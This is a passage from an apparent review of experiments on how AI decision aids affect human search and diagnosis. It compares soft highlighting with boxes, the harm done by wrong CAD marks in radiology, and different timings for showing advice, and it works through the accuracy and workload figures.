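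Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested both kinds of mark in seven online experiments. In four of them, participants looked for handwritten 2s in an array of digits, and a simulated aid made each digit darker or paler according to how likely it was to be a 2. In one of these four, 41 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 digits, with weak aids whose d′ ranged from 0.75 to 1.25. Participants found more targets when the shading was graded than when the aid used only two shades, although the differences were small to medium (0.22 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the aid and when the difference was measured). Both versions used shading, so the advantage must have come from the gradation, not the style of the mark.

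The other three experiments used black-and-white satellite photographs, and the target was a McDonald's restaurant. A neural network examined each photograph in small patches. It correctly classified 89% of patches with a restaurant and 99.5% of patches without one, but each photograph contained so many patches that false alarms were common. The version with boxes averaged six per photograph. No photograph contained more than one restaurant, so at least five of every six boxes were wrong. Because the boxes were identical, a person couldn't tell which to check first. The soft version used a red tint that was stronger where the network was more confident.

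The table shows results from two of these experiments, each with 90 participants. In one, participants heard a buzzer after a wrong click and could keep searching. In the other, they gave one answer per photograph.

| Measure | No marks | Boxes | Soft highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, could keep searching | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Seconds spent on a photograph with no restaurant, could keep searching | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
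| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Average d′, one answer | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

Soft highlighting and boxes both clearly helped. People found more restaurants with soft highlighting than with boxes, but they took longer to decide that a photograph had no restaurant, which matters in work where most images contain no target. Participants who gave one answer also raised more false alarms with either kind of mark than without marks. The advantage of soft highlighting over boxes in d′ was uncertain (p = .057), partly because each person saw only 12 photographs with each display.

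The network alone had a d′ of 2.1 to 2.2, calculated the same way, so people with either kind of mark did better than both the network alone and unaided people. In other experiments, many human-aid teams did worse than the aid alone. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that the network was better at the fine detail of roofs and car parks, while people knew that restaurants tend to be on main roads. Different knowledge would make their errors more independent, and teams gain most when their members' errors are independent.

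Soft highlighting also helped participants find the restaurants that the network had scored too low for a box, about a quarter of the total. Soft highlighting still gave these restaurants a faint tint, and participants found more of them than with boxes or no marks. Boxes did not measurably reduce detection of the unboxed restaurants.

Kneusel and Mozer discuss a similar comparison by Cunningham and colleagues (2016), who call the two kinds of mark analog and binary. Participants searched six patches of coloured dots for one that was slightly redder than the rest. The simulated aid scored each patch using evidence that was independent of the colours and equally informative (a d′ of 2.5). Binary rings marked 90% of targets and 10% of other patches. Analog rings surrounded every patch, in a shade that varied with the aid's score. Fifteen people were more accurate with the analog rings and took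 no longer to answer.

In a follow-up with 12 people, the advantage of analog rings was weaker. It did not depend significantly on whether targets appeared in 50% or 10% of displays. In a third experiment with coloured asterisks, grading only the marks that passed the cutoff still gave better results than using binary marks. A designer could therefore show a few marks of varying strength instead of colouring the whole image.

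These results are more encouraging than those for confidence labels, which often changed people's behaviour without improving their accuracy. This may be because a graded mark helps people decide where to look next, while a label on a single recommendation only helps them judge how far to trust it. But none of these experiments tested professional searchers, and the restaurant task was new to the participants, so experts who already know where to look might gain less.

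### Targets that the aid does not mark

Kneusel and Mozer also review evidence that boxes and circles can make people miss what lies outside them. In a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, radiology residents looked briefly at chest X-rays with one region circled. The circle carried no information, because it was as likely to surround a harmless region as a tumour. Even so, the residents became better at telling tumours from harmless tissue inside the circle and worse at detecting tumours outside it. Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that people missed twice as many targets when an aid marked the wrong place as when it marked nothing.

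Whether marks help overall depends on how accurate the aid is. In a 2001 study by Zheng and colleagues, radiologists performed better with an aid that marked 90% of targets and made one false mark for every two images. When the aid found fewer targets or made more false marks, they did worse than without it, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets.

In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues used eye tracking to study how an aid's marks affect people's search for a letter T among Ls, on cloudy noise that resembled the texture of a mammogram. The aid marked 75% of targets and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports two experiments. In one, the marks helped participants find marked targets but made them miss more unmarked ones. The other found neither a benefit nor a significant cost.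 In both, participants with the aid looked at less of the image.

*Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) then tested whether an aid makes people more likely to overlook the targets it misses when targets are rare, as cancers are in screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students looked for a T with and without an aid, in images of which either 50% or 10% contained one. With the aid, they were less likely to find a T that it had missed, especially at 10% prevalence. In a separate experiment, the aid showed its results only for places that participants had selected, and its misses no longer affected them.

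The researchers suggest that people who expect the aid to mark targets demand stronger evidence before they report anything unmarked. This is partly sensible, because a target is less likely when there is no mark. Suppose an aid marks 90% of images that contain a target and 10% of images that don't. If half of all images contain a target, 10% of the unmarked ones do. At a prevalence of 10%, only 1.2% of the unmarked images contain a target, and at a prevalence of 1%, only 0.1% do. Someone who uses a binary aid ideally raises their cutoff when there is no mark, and so misses some targets they would otherwise have reported. The extra misses alone therefore do not prove that people are using the aid badly.

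People who search less of the image lose evidence that could have exposed the aid's mistake, while those who only raise the cutoff still use everything they see. It is hard to tell from studies that record only the final answers whether people searched less or raised the cutoff. The cutoff that produces the most correct answers may also be too strict for a radiologist, who has good reason to accept many false alarms to avoid missing one cancer.

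Warnings can reduce the harm from wrong marks. In an experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, some participants received explicit instructions about this harm. They missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms when the marks were wrong, and did not miss more cancers when the marks were right. The improvement came from better discrimination, not from a change in cutoff. But wrong marks still influenced people who had been told not to use them.

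### Arrows, maps and pictures

A mark that is easier to follow can be harder to ignore when it is wrong. Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* with 56 students who wore headsets that overlaid images on a real room. The room contained 48 similar objects made of coloured toy blocks. Before each search, the students studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that always pointed towards the target, a map of the room with the target marked, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

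The arrow made people fastest, followed by the map. The picture made them slower but more accurate than no cue. For half the participants, the cues were wrong on 17% of trials. In this group, people with the arrow were right 89% of the time when it was correct but only 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. People did about as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow.

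Accuracy with the arrow was therefore 9 percentage points higher than with the picture when the cue was right and 30 points lower when it was wrong. By the same calculation as for recommendations, the arrow leads to more correct answers if it is right more than 30/39, or 77%, of the time. At 83% reliability, the expected accuracy is 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture. The arrow is also much faster, so it seems the better choice unless its errors are especially serious.

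The difference between 13% and 43% needs careful interpretation because only the arrow and the map gave false information on the "wrong" trials. On those trials, the target was missing from the room and a similar object had taken its place. The arrow and the map directed people to the lookalike, but the picture still showed the true target, which helped people notice the substitution. In Kundel and Nodine's terms, the arrow supported the search, and the picture supported recognition and the decision. An interface that showed both might keep much of the arrow's speed while making a wrong arrow easier to detect, but Warden and colleagues did not test that combination.

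In an earlier military study, soldiers received cues that were 85% reliable, either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset helped more when the cue was right and did more harm when it was wrong. It also made soldiers less likely to notice other important threats that had no cue, much as a circle on an X-ray can draw attention away from a tumour outside it.

### What radiologists look at

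Two eye-tracking studies of radiologists seem to have opposite results on whether marks narrow the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The aid marked suspicious places with circles or diamonds and scored each from 1 to 100. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which had a nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes, visible from the start, to imitate an aid that correctly marked 80% of abnormal images (80% sensitivity) and left 80% of normal ones unmarked (80% specificity).

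| Measure | Mammograms, without aid → with aid | Chest X-rays, change with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 s → 30.8 s (not significant) | 4.9 s longer |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s → 5.4 s | 1.3 s longer |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s → 3.8 s (not significant) | 1.3 s shorter |
| Area covered | 11.1% → 9.5% of the breast | 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs |

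With the aid, the radiologists in both studies looked longer at lesions, but those reading mammograms covered less of the image and those reading chest X-rays covered more.

The timing of the marks probably explains why they led readers to lesions sooner in one study but not in the other. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Gommers and colleagues' explanation that radiologists began with their usual search and saw the marks only after clicking a button. Marks that appeared this late could hardly have brought their eyes to a lesion sooner. Matsumoto and colleagues' readers had the boxes from the beginning and could go straight to them. Matsumoto and colleagues describe the result as a "find fast, verify thoroughly" pattern.

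The order of the sessions is a more serious problem for the chest X-ray study. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. By the second session they had more practice with the task and had already seen every image, so they might have read faster and looked at less of each image even if the boxes had no effect. This could account for some or all of the extra reading time and coverage that Matsumoto and colleagues attribute to the boxes. Practice cannot explain why the radiologists found lesions sooner with the boxes, because it should have helped them more in the later session.

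The two studies also measured coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze crossed, including during jumps between fixations, when people take in little detail. A reader who looks back and forth between a box and the rest of the lung would score high on this measure without necessarily inspecting much. Their eye-movement results also come only from X-rays on which a box correctly marked a nodule, so they do not show how widely people search when the aid has missed something.

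Another likely cause is the quality of the aids. Gommers and colleagues' readers became more accurate with the aid. Their area under the curve, the chance that a reader gives a cancer case a higher suspicion rating than a healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, commented in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* that the aid alone did better than the readers with the aid. The readers could therefore reasonably concentrate on its marks. In the chest X-ray study, the readers knew that the boxes had only 80% sensitivity and specificity, so they had more reason to check.

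The boxes did not clearly make the chest X-ray readers better. Calculated from their published hit and false-alarm rates, the three readers' d′ was 2.10, 1.15 and 2.09 without the boxes, and 1.60, 1.77 and 1.92 with them. The simulated aid's own d′ was 1.68. All three readers scored closer to the aid with the boxes, which meant a higher score for the weakest reader and lower scores for the other two, although practice may have improved their scores in the session without boxes.

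The readers also differed in ways the averages do not show. With boxes, one radiologist took a median of about 5 seconds per image, while the other two took 13 and 15 seconds. On 12 X-rays that had a nodule but on which the aid drew no box, the fastest reader found eight nodules in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. The other two each found slightly more in the session with boxes. The same layout seems to have encouraged one reader to rely on the aid and the others to check it, but three readers are too few to show which reaction is typical.

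In a third study, Taib, Chen and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when the aid misses a cancer. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without an aid and, six weeks later, with a commercial one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the aid missed fell from 71% without the aid to 39% with it. It also reports that they made 0.44 fixations per second with the aid instead of 0.47, and that the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, says the researchers attribute the readers' misses to reduced search effort.

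The changes in eye movements seem too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Averages over a whole mammogram could hide a failure to look at one crucial place. Alternatively, readers may have looked at many of the missed cancers but dismissed them because the aid had not marked them, which would be a decision error. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to report how often each reader looked at the missed cancer.

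Readers did better with the aid even on the 14 healthy mammograms that it marked wrongly, correctly clearing 39% of them with it and 21% without it. The scores may have helped. On one healthy mammogram with three false marks, the scores were only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it without the aid, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the others, which a box without a score could not do. Marks also took time to check. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

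The controls and lists around an image also take attention. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, dentists read X-rays with or without an aid's output. They spent a median of 5.5 seconds looking at the controls and lists with the aid and 2.3 seconds without it. They did not spend significantly less time on the X-ray itself, so the aid added to their work instead of replacing part of their search.

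### Boxing the finding and keeping the result on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, varied whether a box accompanied the aid's verdict and whether radiologists were told that the hospital would keep the verdict in the patient's file. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The aid was fictitious, and its verdict was wrong on 12 images. "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment.

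| Condition | Cancers missed when the aid wrongly said "Normal" (4 images) | False alarms when the aid wrongly said "Abnormal" (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdict only, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdict only, deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdict and box, kept on file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The aid's wrong verdicts did substantial harm in every condition. When the verdict was kept on file, radiologists missed fewer cancers if the aid marked the image with boxes (p = .04), but the difference in false alarms was not significant.

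The reduction in missed cancers is surprising because the aid drew boxes only on images it called abnormal, so none of those four images had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists with more energy to search the unmarked ones. Alternatively, people who are used to seeing a specific location may be more suspicious of a bare "Normal". But the condition with boxes always came last, so the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time and may simply have learned from the earlier sessions. Five radiologists reading four images gives only 20 readings, so the difference between 33% and 21% is just two or three readings.

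The comparison between kept and deleted verdicts has a better design, since some radiologists started with the kept condition and others with the deleted one. Radiologists raised more false alarms when the verdict would stay on file (p = .03), but only by about two readings out of 40. They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an aid when the disagreement will be recorded, because the record could count against them in a lawsuit. Some of the doctors in Mastrianni and colleagues' emergency study had the same worry. The radiologists in this experiment faced no legal risk, so the effect could be larger in a hospital. Deleting the verdicts might make radiologists more independent, but it would remove the records that a hospital needs to find out how often the aid is wrong.

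## When the advice appears

An interface can show the same advice from the start or only after the user has examined the case, and the timing affects how much people use the advice, how often it misleads them and how long each case takes. In Gommers and colleagues' study, radiologists searched each mammogram before clicking to see the aid's marks, while readers in Matsumoto and colleagues' study saw the aid's boxes on the chest X-ray from the start.

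### Four sequences

- Advice from the start: the user sees the case and the aid's output together and gives one answer. This is a one-step sequence, which radiologists call concurrent reading.
- Advice after a first judgement: the user examines the case alone and records an answer. The interface then shows the aid's output, and the user confirms or changes the answer. This is a two-step sequence.
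- Advice on request: the interface hides the aid's output until the user asks for it, by clicking a button or a place on the image. The user can finish a case without ever seeing it.
- Advice on disagreement: the user answers alone, and the software compares the answer with the aid's. If they match, the user moves on. If they differ, the user sees the aid's answer and decides again. The alert that German breast screening programmes show after a radiologist's normal reading is similar.

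Kim and colleagues' simulated course-advising service shows how advice on request differs from advice on disagreement. In one version, the adviser had to call up the AI assistant before it could find the student's invalid course. In another, the assistant checked every choice and flagged the error automatically. Advice on request therefore depends on the user suspecting a problem. Advice on disagreement can catch errors the user doesn't suspect, but the software needs an answer from the user that it can compare with the aid's.

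### The case for answering first

The main argument for having people make a judgement before they see the advice is that it prevents them from anchoring on the aid's answer. A radiologist who has already looked at the image has some evidence of their own to set against the aid's. Judging first also helps keep the person's errors independent of the aid's, which the formula for an ideal team requires.

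However, as the experiments with deadlines suggested, the user's own first answer can also become an anchor. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) gives several psychological reasons why people might not revise it. They have put effort into it, they tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and changing it means admitting a mistake. One study it cites found that people regretted decisions more after reversing them, even though the reversals improved the results. Requiring a first answer could therefore replace overreliance with underreliance, which would be worse if the aid is better than the user.

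### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues compared one-step and two-step reading among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. The aid gave a confidence figure for every finding, and the interface put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the aid's output with the image. The other eight had to complete their answers, click a button to see the output, and then decide whether to change anything.

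Final answers matched the aid's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group (p = .04). The difference is small partly because only about 7% of the findings were present, so most answers were an easy "no". When the aid flagged a finding, one-step readers reported it 71% of the time and two-step readers 65%.

The triangles themselves seem to have caused much of this difference. A finding with a confidence of 59% is hardly less likely than one with 60%, but only the second got a triangle. One-step readers reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). Two-step readers reported 25% and 40%. The effect was weaker for findings that need urgent care, which the two groups reported almost equally often when the aid flagged them (67% and 65%).

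The two-step readers largely ignored the advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the aid's. This was probably a mistake, because the aid was right on 94% of findings and the readers were right on 90%. Their final answers differed from the aid's on 11% of findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so either the reader or the aid was right in each disagreement. The aid's lead of 4 percentage points therefore means that it was right on about 7.5 of those 11 points, or about two-thirds of the disagreements.

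Even so, the one-step readers were right 91% of the time, only slightly more often than the two-step readers, because they followed bad advice as well as good. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they were right 96% of the time when the aid was right, compared with 94% for the two-step readers. When the aid was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. No group worked without the aid, so the experiment does not show how much either sequence helped.

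One-step and two-step readers both averaged about 190 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected two-step reading to take longer. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so an experiment with 19 people could easily have missed a difference of half a minute. The two-step readers felt that they had lost time, and rated the aid 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 from the one-step readers. They found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the one-step readers, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .11).

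The one-step readers also seem to have taken disagreement more seriously. When they reported a finding the aid had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for two-step readers. The layout may have contributed to this difference, because the two-step readers had to go back over a list of 33 answers they thought they had finished. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking readers to review only the disagreements instead.

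### Delays, requests and forced first answers

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone stop and think before deciding, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of such a step with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. The aid identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to detect that ingredient in the photograph.

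Some participants saw the aid's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Measure | No aid | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
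| Right ingredient, aid wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the aid's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but raised overall accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the aid was wrong, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Participants must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the aid was right. They became more sceptical of the aid in general and only partly better at telling its good advice from its bad.

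Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Across the experiment, the people who liked and trusted the aid most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A hospital that chose the layout its doctors preferred could therefore choose the one that leads to more overreliance.

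Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%, but these participants also trusted and liked the designs less than immediate advice. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing may mainly help people who already perform well, which is possible, but a significant result in only one half does not prove that the halves differ.

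### An experiment in which a first answer made things worse

Spillner and colleagues' experiment on predicting student dropouts, published in March 2026, had a different result. In it, 152 people saw the aid's prediction together with the student's record, and 146 had to answer before seeing the prediction. The aid was wrong about four of the 15 students. According to the abstract, there was no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance, but in the detailed results, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the group that answered first (p = .001).

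Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on an answer were more open to the aid's advice. These people also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study compared with 13.8 for the others, or about ten seconds more per student if all the extra time went on the decisions. Their accuracy rose from 67% before the advice to about the same as the aid's 73% after it. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions from the aid, so the result may depend partly on those cases.

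Spillner and colleagues' participants gave up 35% of the answers that conflicted with the aid's, while the veterinary radiologists gave up about 5%. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and could look at the image again. Many of Spillner and colleagues' participants knew something about universities, but they had only a table of grades and personal details, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. People are probably more likely to keep a first answer when they have good reason to believe it than when they are partly guessing.

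How easily people can notice the aid's errors may also matter. Participants who looked for the carbohydrates themselves could notice that the aid had missed the rice, but a wrong prediction about a student's future is harder to notice. This could explain why answering before seeing the advice reduced overreliance in one task and not in the other, although no experiment here varied how visible the aid's errors were.

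A short deadline can anchor people more strongly to their first answer. In an experiment that Swaroop and colleagues describe, this usually happened when people had less time to revise, but cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect. If a two-step display gives a screener only a second to reconsider, the advice may have little effect.

### Marks that appear when a radiologist clicks

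In mammography, Rianne Hupse and colleagues in the Netherlands ran the best-known test of advice on request. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* (CAD is computer-aided detection) reports that nine screening radiologists and three residents twice read the same 200 mammograms, 80 of which showed cancer.

In one session, readers first reported what they saw without the aid, which then outlined every region that scored above a cutoff. In the other session, the aid's marks stayed hidden unless a reader clicked on a suspicious place that the aid had also marked. The outline then appeared with a score for how suspicious the place was.

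Readers detected 84% of the cancers with the automatic outlines and 91% with marks on request. While keeping false alarms low, they correctly located an average of 57% of the cancers without an aid and 62% with marks on request (p = .009). The automatic outlines made no difference to this average.

Readers saw fewer false marks in the on-request session because they clicked on only a few places. But the interface also gave them scores, which the automatic outlines did not have, so the advantage may come partly from the scores and not only from the timing. A score could help a reader who has found a mass but is unsure what it is, which is what Hupse and colleagues intended. They believe radiologists miss masses mainly by misinterpreting them, not overlooking them.

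An aid that shows its results only for areas the reader already suspects can't prevent search errors, in which the reader never notices the cancer. But readers are less likely to be reassured when it shows nothing for the rest of the image. This may be why the aid's misses did no harm when Drew and colleagues hid its results in the same way.

Clicking for advice doesn't have to take much time. In a forerunner of the Dutch study, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), readers averaged 85.9 seconds per case with marks on request and 84.7 seconds with no aid. With the aid, their sensitivity at a low rate of false alarms rose from 25% to 35%.

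### Keeping the verdict from the people who decide

In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues studied an arrangement in which nobody sees the aid's verdict. One person judges the case alone, and the software compares their answer with the aid's. If the two answers match, that answer is final. Otherwise, a second person judges the case without knowing about the disagreement, and their answer is final. With two possible diagnoses, this amounts to a majority vote among the two people and the aid.

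The researchers compared this arrangement with one-step and two-step advice on four medical tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and participants | People alone | Aid alone | Advice from the start | Advice after a first answer | Verdict kept hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, 14 radiologists | 76 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 87 |
| Heart traces (ECG), 44 clinicians and students | 54 | 70 | 82 | 66 | 63 |
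| Spinal X-rays, 16 orthopaedists | 79 | 78 | – | 88 | 89 |
| Endoscopy videos, 256 specialists and trainees | 77 | 82 | – | 80 | 85 |

The researchers simulated the hidden-verdict arrangement, rather than testing it directly, by drawing at random from answers that participants had given before seeing any advice. This arrangement came first in three of the four tasks, though it was not significantly better than the two-step sequence for the spinal X-rays.

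The formula behind the result is simple. If people are right with probability H, the aid is right with probability A, and all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the vote is

HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the aid are both right, where only the aid is right and the second person sides with it, and where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. For the knee scans, the sum is 0.61 + 0.15 + 0.12, or about 87%, which matches the simulation. For the endoscopy videos, the sum is 88%, but the simulation reached only 85%, probably because the videos that were hard for people were also hard for the aid. With the heart traces, the second person was right little more than half the time, so letting that person settle disagreements lost much of the aid's advantage.

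Hiding the verdict has an advantage in this comparison because that arrangement adds a second person on every disputed case, while the others rely on one person. The improvement may come from the extra opinion rather than from hiding the advice. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to let the second person see the verdict in half of the disputed cases.

The results for one-step and two-step advice are easier to compare. The radiologists who read knee scans agreed with the aid 68% of the time both before and after they saw its advice, so they gained almost nothing from the two-step sequence. They did better with advice from the start, although they used the two sequences on different scans. The 16-point gap on the heart traces looks too large to be due to timing alone. If a person's errors and the aid's were independent, someone who always chose the right answer when either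 had it would score 86%. The group that had advice from the start scored 82%, close to that, so it may have contained better readers.

### Deliberate friction

In one experiment from doctoral research in Milan, the aid gave no verdict. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After giving a first answer, they saw three similar past cases with known diagnoses, two that supported their answer and one that contradicted it. The designer wanted to slow the doctors down and make them reason, without giving them an answer to copy.

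Without seeing the aid's verdict, the doctors changed 16 of their 288 answers. Eleven changes corrected an error and five introduced one, so accuracy rose from 79% to 81%, a change that was not statistically significant. In Cabitza and colleagues' study of spinal X-rays, the same number of orthopaedists also started at 79% but reached 88% after seeing an aid's verdict. If the two groups were comparable, withholding the verdict prevented overreliance but also lost most of the gain in accuracy.

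Another version gave the verdict, then showed two similar cases, one the aid had got right and one it had got wrong. This was meant to make doctors consider how far to trust the aid on the current image. They changed about 4% of their answers, more often for the worse, but the more experienced doctors rated the extra cases as more useful than the less experienced doctors did. As in the meals experiment, users' opinions poorly predicted their results.

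Users do not always dislike friction. Eleven Swiss radiologists tried two interfaces for MRI scans in the same research project. One gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject, and the other offered three or four diagnoses, with evidence for each that they could open and compare. They thought the second would fit their working conditions better (a median of 5.0 against 3.4) and found it about equally easy to use. The study did not test their accuracy and used still images they could not scroll through. But unlike a forced wait or a second confirmation, which only takes up time, the second interface gave them information to reason with.

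### What each sequence costs in a working day

Suppose someone spends six hours a day making decisions. They would get through 4,320 cases at five seconds each, or 36 at ten minutes each. Suppose also that dealing with advice as a separate step takes 2 seconds in the fast task and 30 seconds in the slow one, and that they request advice on 10% of the fast cases and 50% of the slow ones.

The other sequences depend on how often the person and the aid disagree. In the slow task, the rate could be 32%, as it was for the knee scans. For the fast task, the earlier example had 1,000 bags, 20 of them with threats, and an aid that is right on 90% of threats and 90% of harmless bags. If a screener alone catches 80% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, and the screener's errors are independent of the aid's, they disagree on about 14% of bags.

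| Sequence | Extra time per day, five-second task | Extra time per day, ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | none | none |
| Advice after a first judgement | 2 h 24 min | 18 min |
| Advice on request | 14 min | 9 min |
| Advice on disagreement | 20 min | 6 min |
| Second person settles disagreements, verdict hidden | 51 min | 1 h 55 min |

The times in the table are assumptions, but asking for a first judgement would still slow the fast task considerably if the extra step took half as long. With a 2-second step, the screener would finish about 3,090 cases in six hours instead of 4,320. The luggage experiments could not measure this loss because their viewing times were fixed. A 30-second wait for each case would add 36 hours to the fast task across 4,320 cases. It might add no time to the slow task, because the radiologist could read the scan while waiting.

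For five-second decisions, the remaining options are to show advice from the start, on request, or when the aid disagrees with the screener. Advice from the start is quickest but encourages people to search less. Requesting advice takes little time, but a screener who has not noticed a weapon has no reason to ask. Advice on disagreement fits a two-button task well, because the software can check the screener's normal response. However, it produces many false alerts. In the example above, the aid would flag 97 of the bags that the screener had cleared, and fewer than four would contain a threat. A screener might soon dismiss these alerts by habit, so it would be sensible to interrupt only when the aid's confidence is very high.

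When each decision takes ten minutes, asking users to make their own judgement before seeing the advice means they complete about two fewer cases a day. A more serious drawback is that experts then ignore some good advice. This approach makes most sense when the aid is no better than its users and they can recognise its mistakes. If the aid is clearly better, showing its advice from the start will probably produce more correct answers, but also lead users to accept more of the aid's errors. Showing advice only when the aid disagrees with the user would save the user from reviewing answers that the aid supports, but radiologists would have to enter their findings in a form that software can compare, not just write a report.

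A workplace can use different sequences for different cases. Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step sequence mainly for measuring how people use an aid, and think a one-step sequence may suit everyday work better. An airport could ask screeners for an answer before the advice appears on a random 5% of bags, which would take about seven minutes of a screener's day. This would show how often the advice leads screeners to change a right answer to a wrong one, at least for bags whose contents the airport knows, such as those with projected threats.

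## Layouts that help a diagnostician gather evidence

Delaying an aid's verdict only gives a radiologist time to think. Other aids support the work that leads up to a diagnosis by checking the user's reasoning step by step, finding similar cases, or showing how well the evidence fits each possible diagnosis. The common advice for diagnostic tasks is to use these layouts, though most of the experiments on them are small.

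### What makes a finding useful

Diagnosticians rarely collect all the evidence before they start to interpret it. In a model of clinical reasoning by Elstein and colleagues, a doctor thinks of a few hypotheses, then looks for information that would confirm or rule them out. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) summarise this model in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* and note that experienced doctors often work faster by recognising the pattern of a familiar disease.

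A finding helps to choose between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

odds of A against B after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding if A is true ÷ chance if B is true)

Suppose a CT scan shows a shadow in a patient's lung, and the radiologist initially considers cancer, pneumonia and an old scar equally likely. The table gives invented figures for how often each cause would produce each finding, and shows whether the finding counts for or against that cause.

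| Finding | Cancer | Pneumonia | Old scar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow is 2 cm across | Neutral (50%) | Neutral (50%) | Neutral (50%) |
| Edge is irregular | For (80%) | Against (40%) | Against (40%) |
| Patient has no fever | For (90%) | Against (20%) | For (90%) |
| Same shadow on a scan from two years ago | Not yet checked (5%) | Not yet checked (1%) | Not yet checked (90%) |

The size of the shadow makes no difference. If the findings are independent within each diagnosis, multiplying the chances of an irregular edge and no fever gives 0.72 for cancer, 0.08 for pneumonia and 0.36 for a scar. Dividing each by their total gives 62%, 7% and 31%.

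A verdict layout would put a box around the shadow with the words "Probable cancer, 62%" beside it. An evidence layout would show the table and leave the conclusion to the radiologist, who could see from it that the main doubt is between cancer and a scar, and that the earlier scan could settle it. If the shadow was already there two years ago, the chance of cancer falls to 10% and the chance of a scar rises to 90%. A radiologist who saw only the verdict would have to think of checking the earlier scan without any prompt from the screen.

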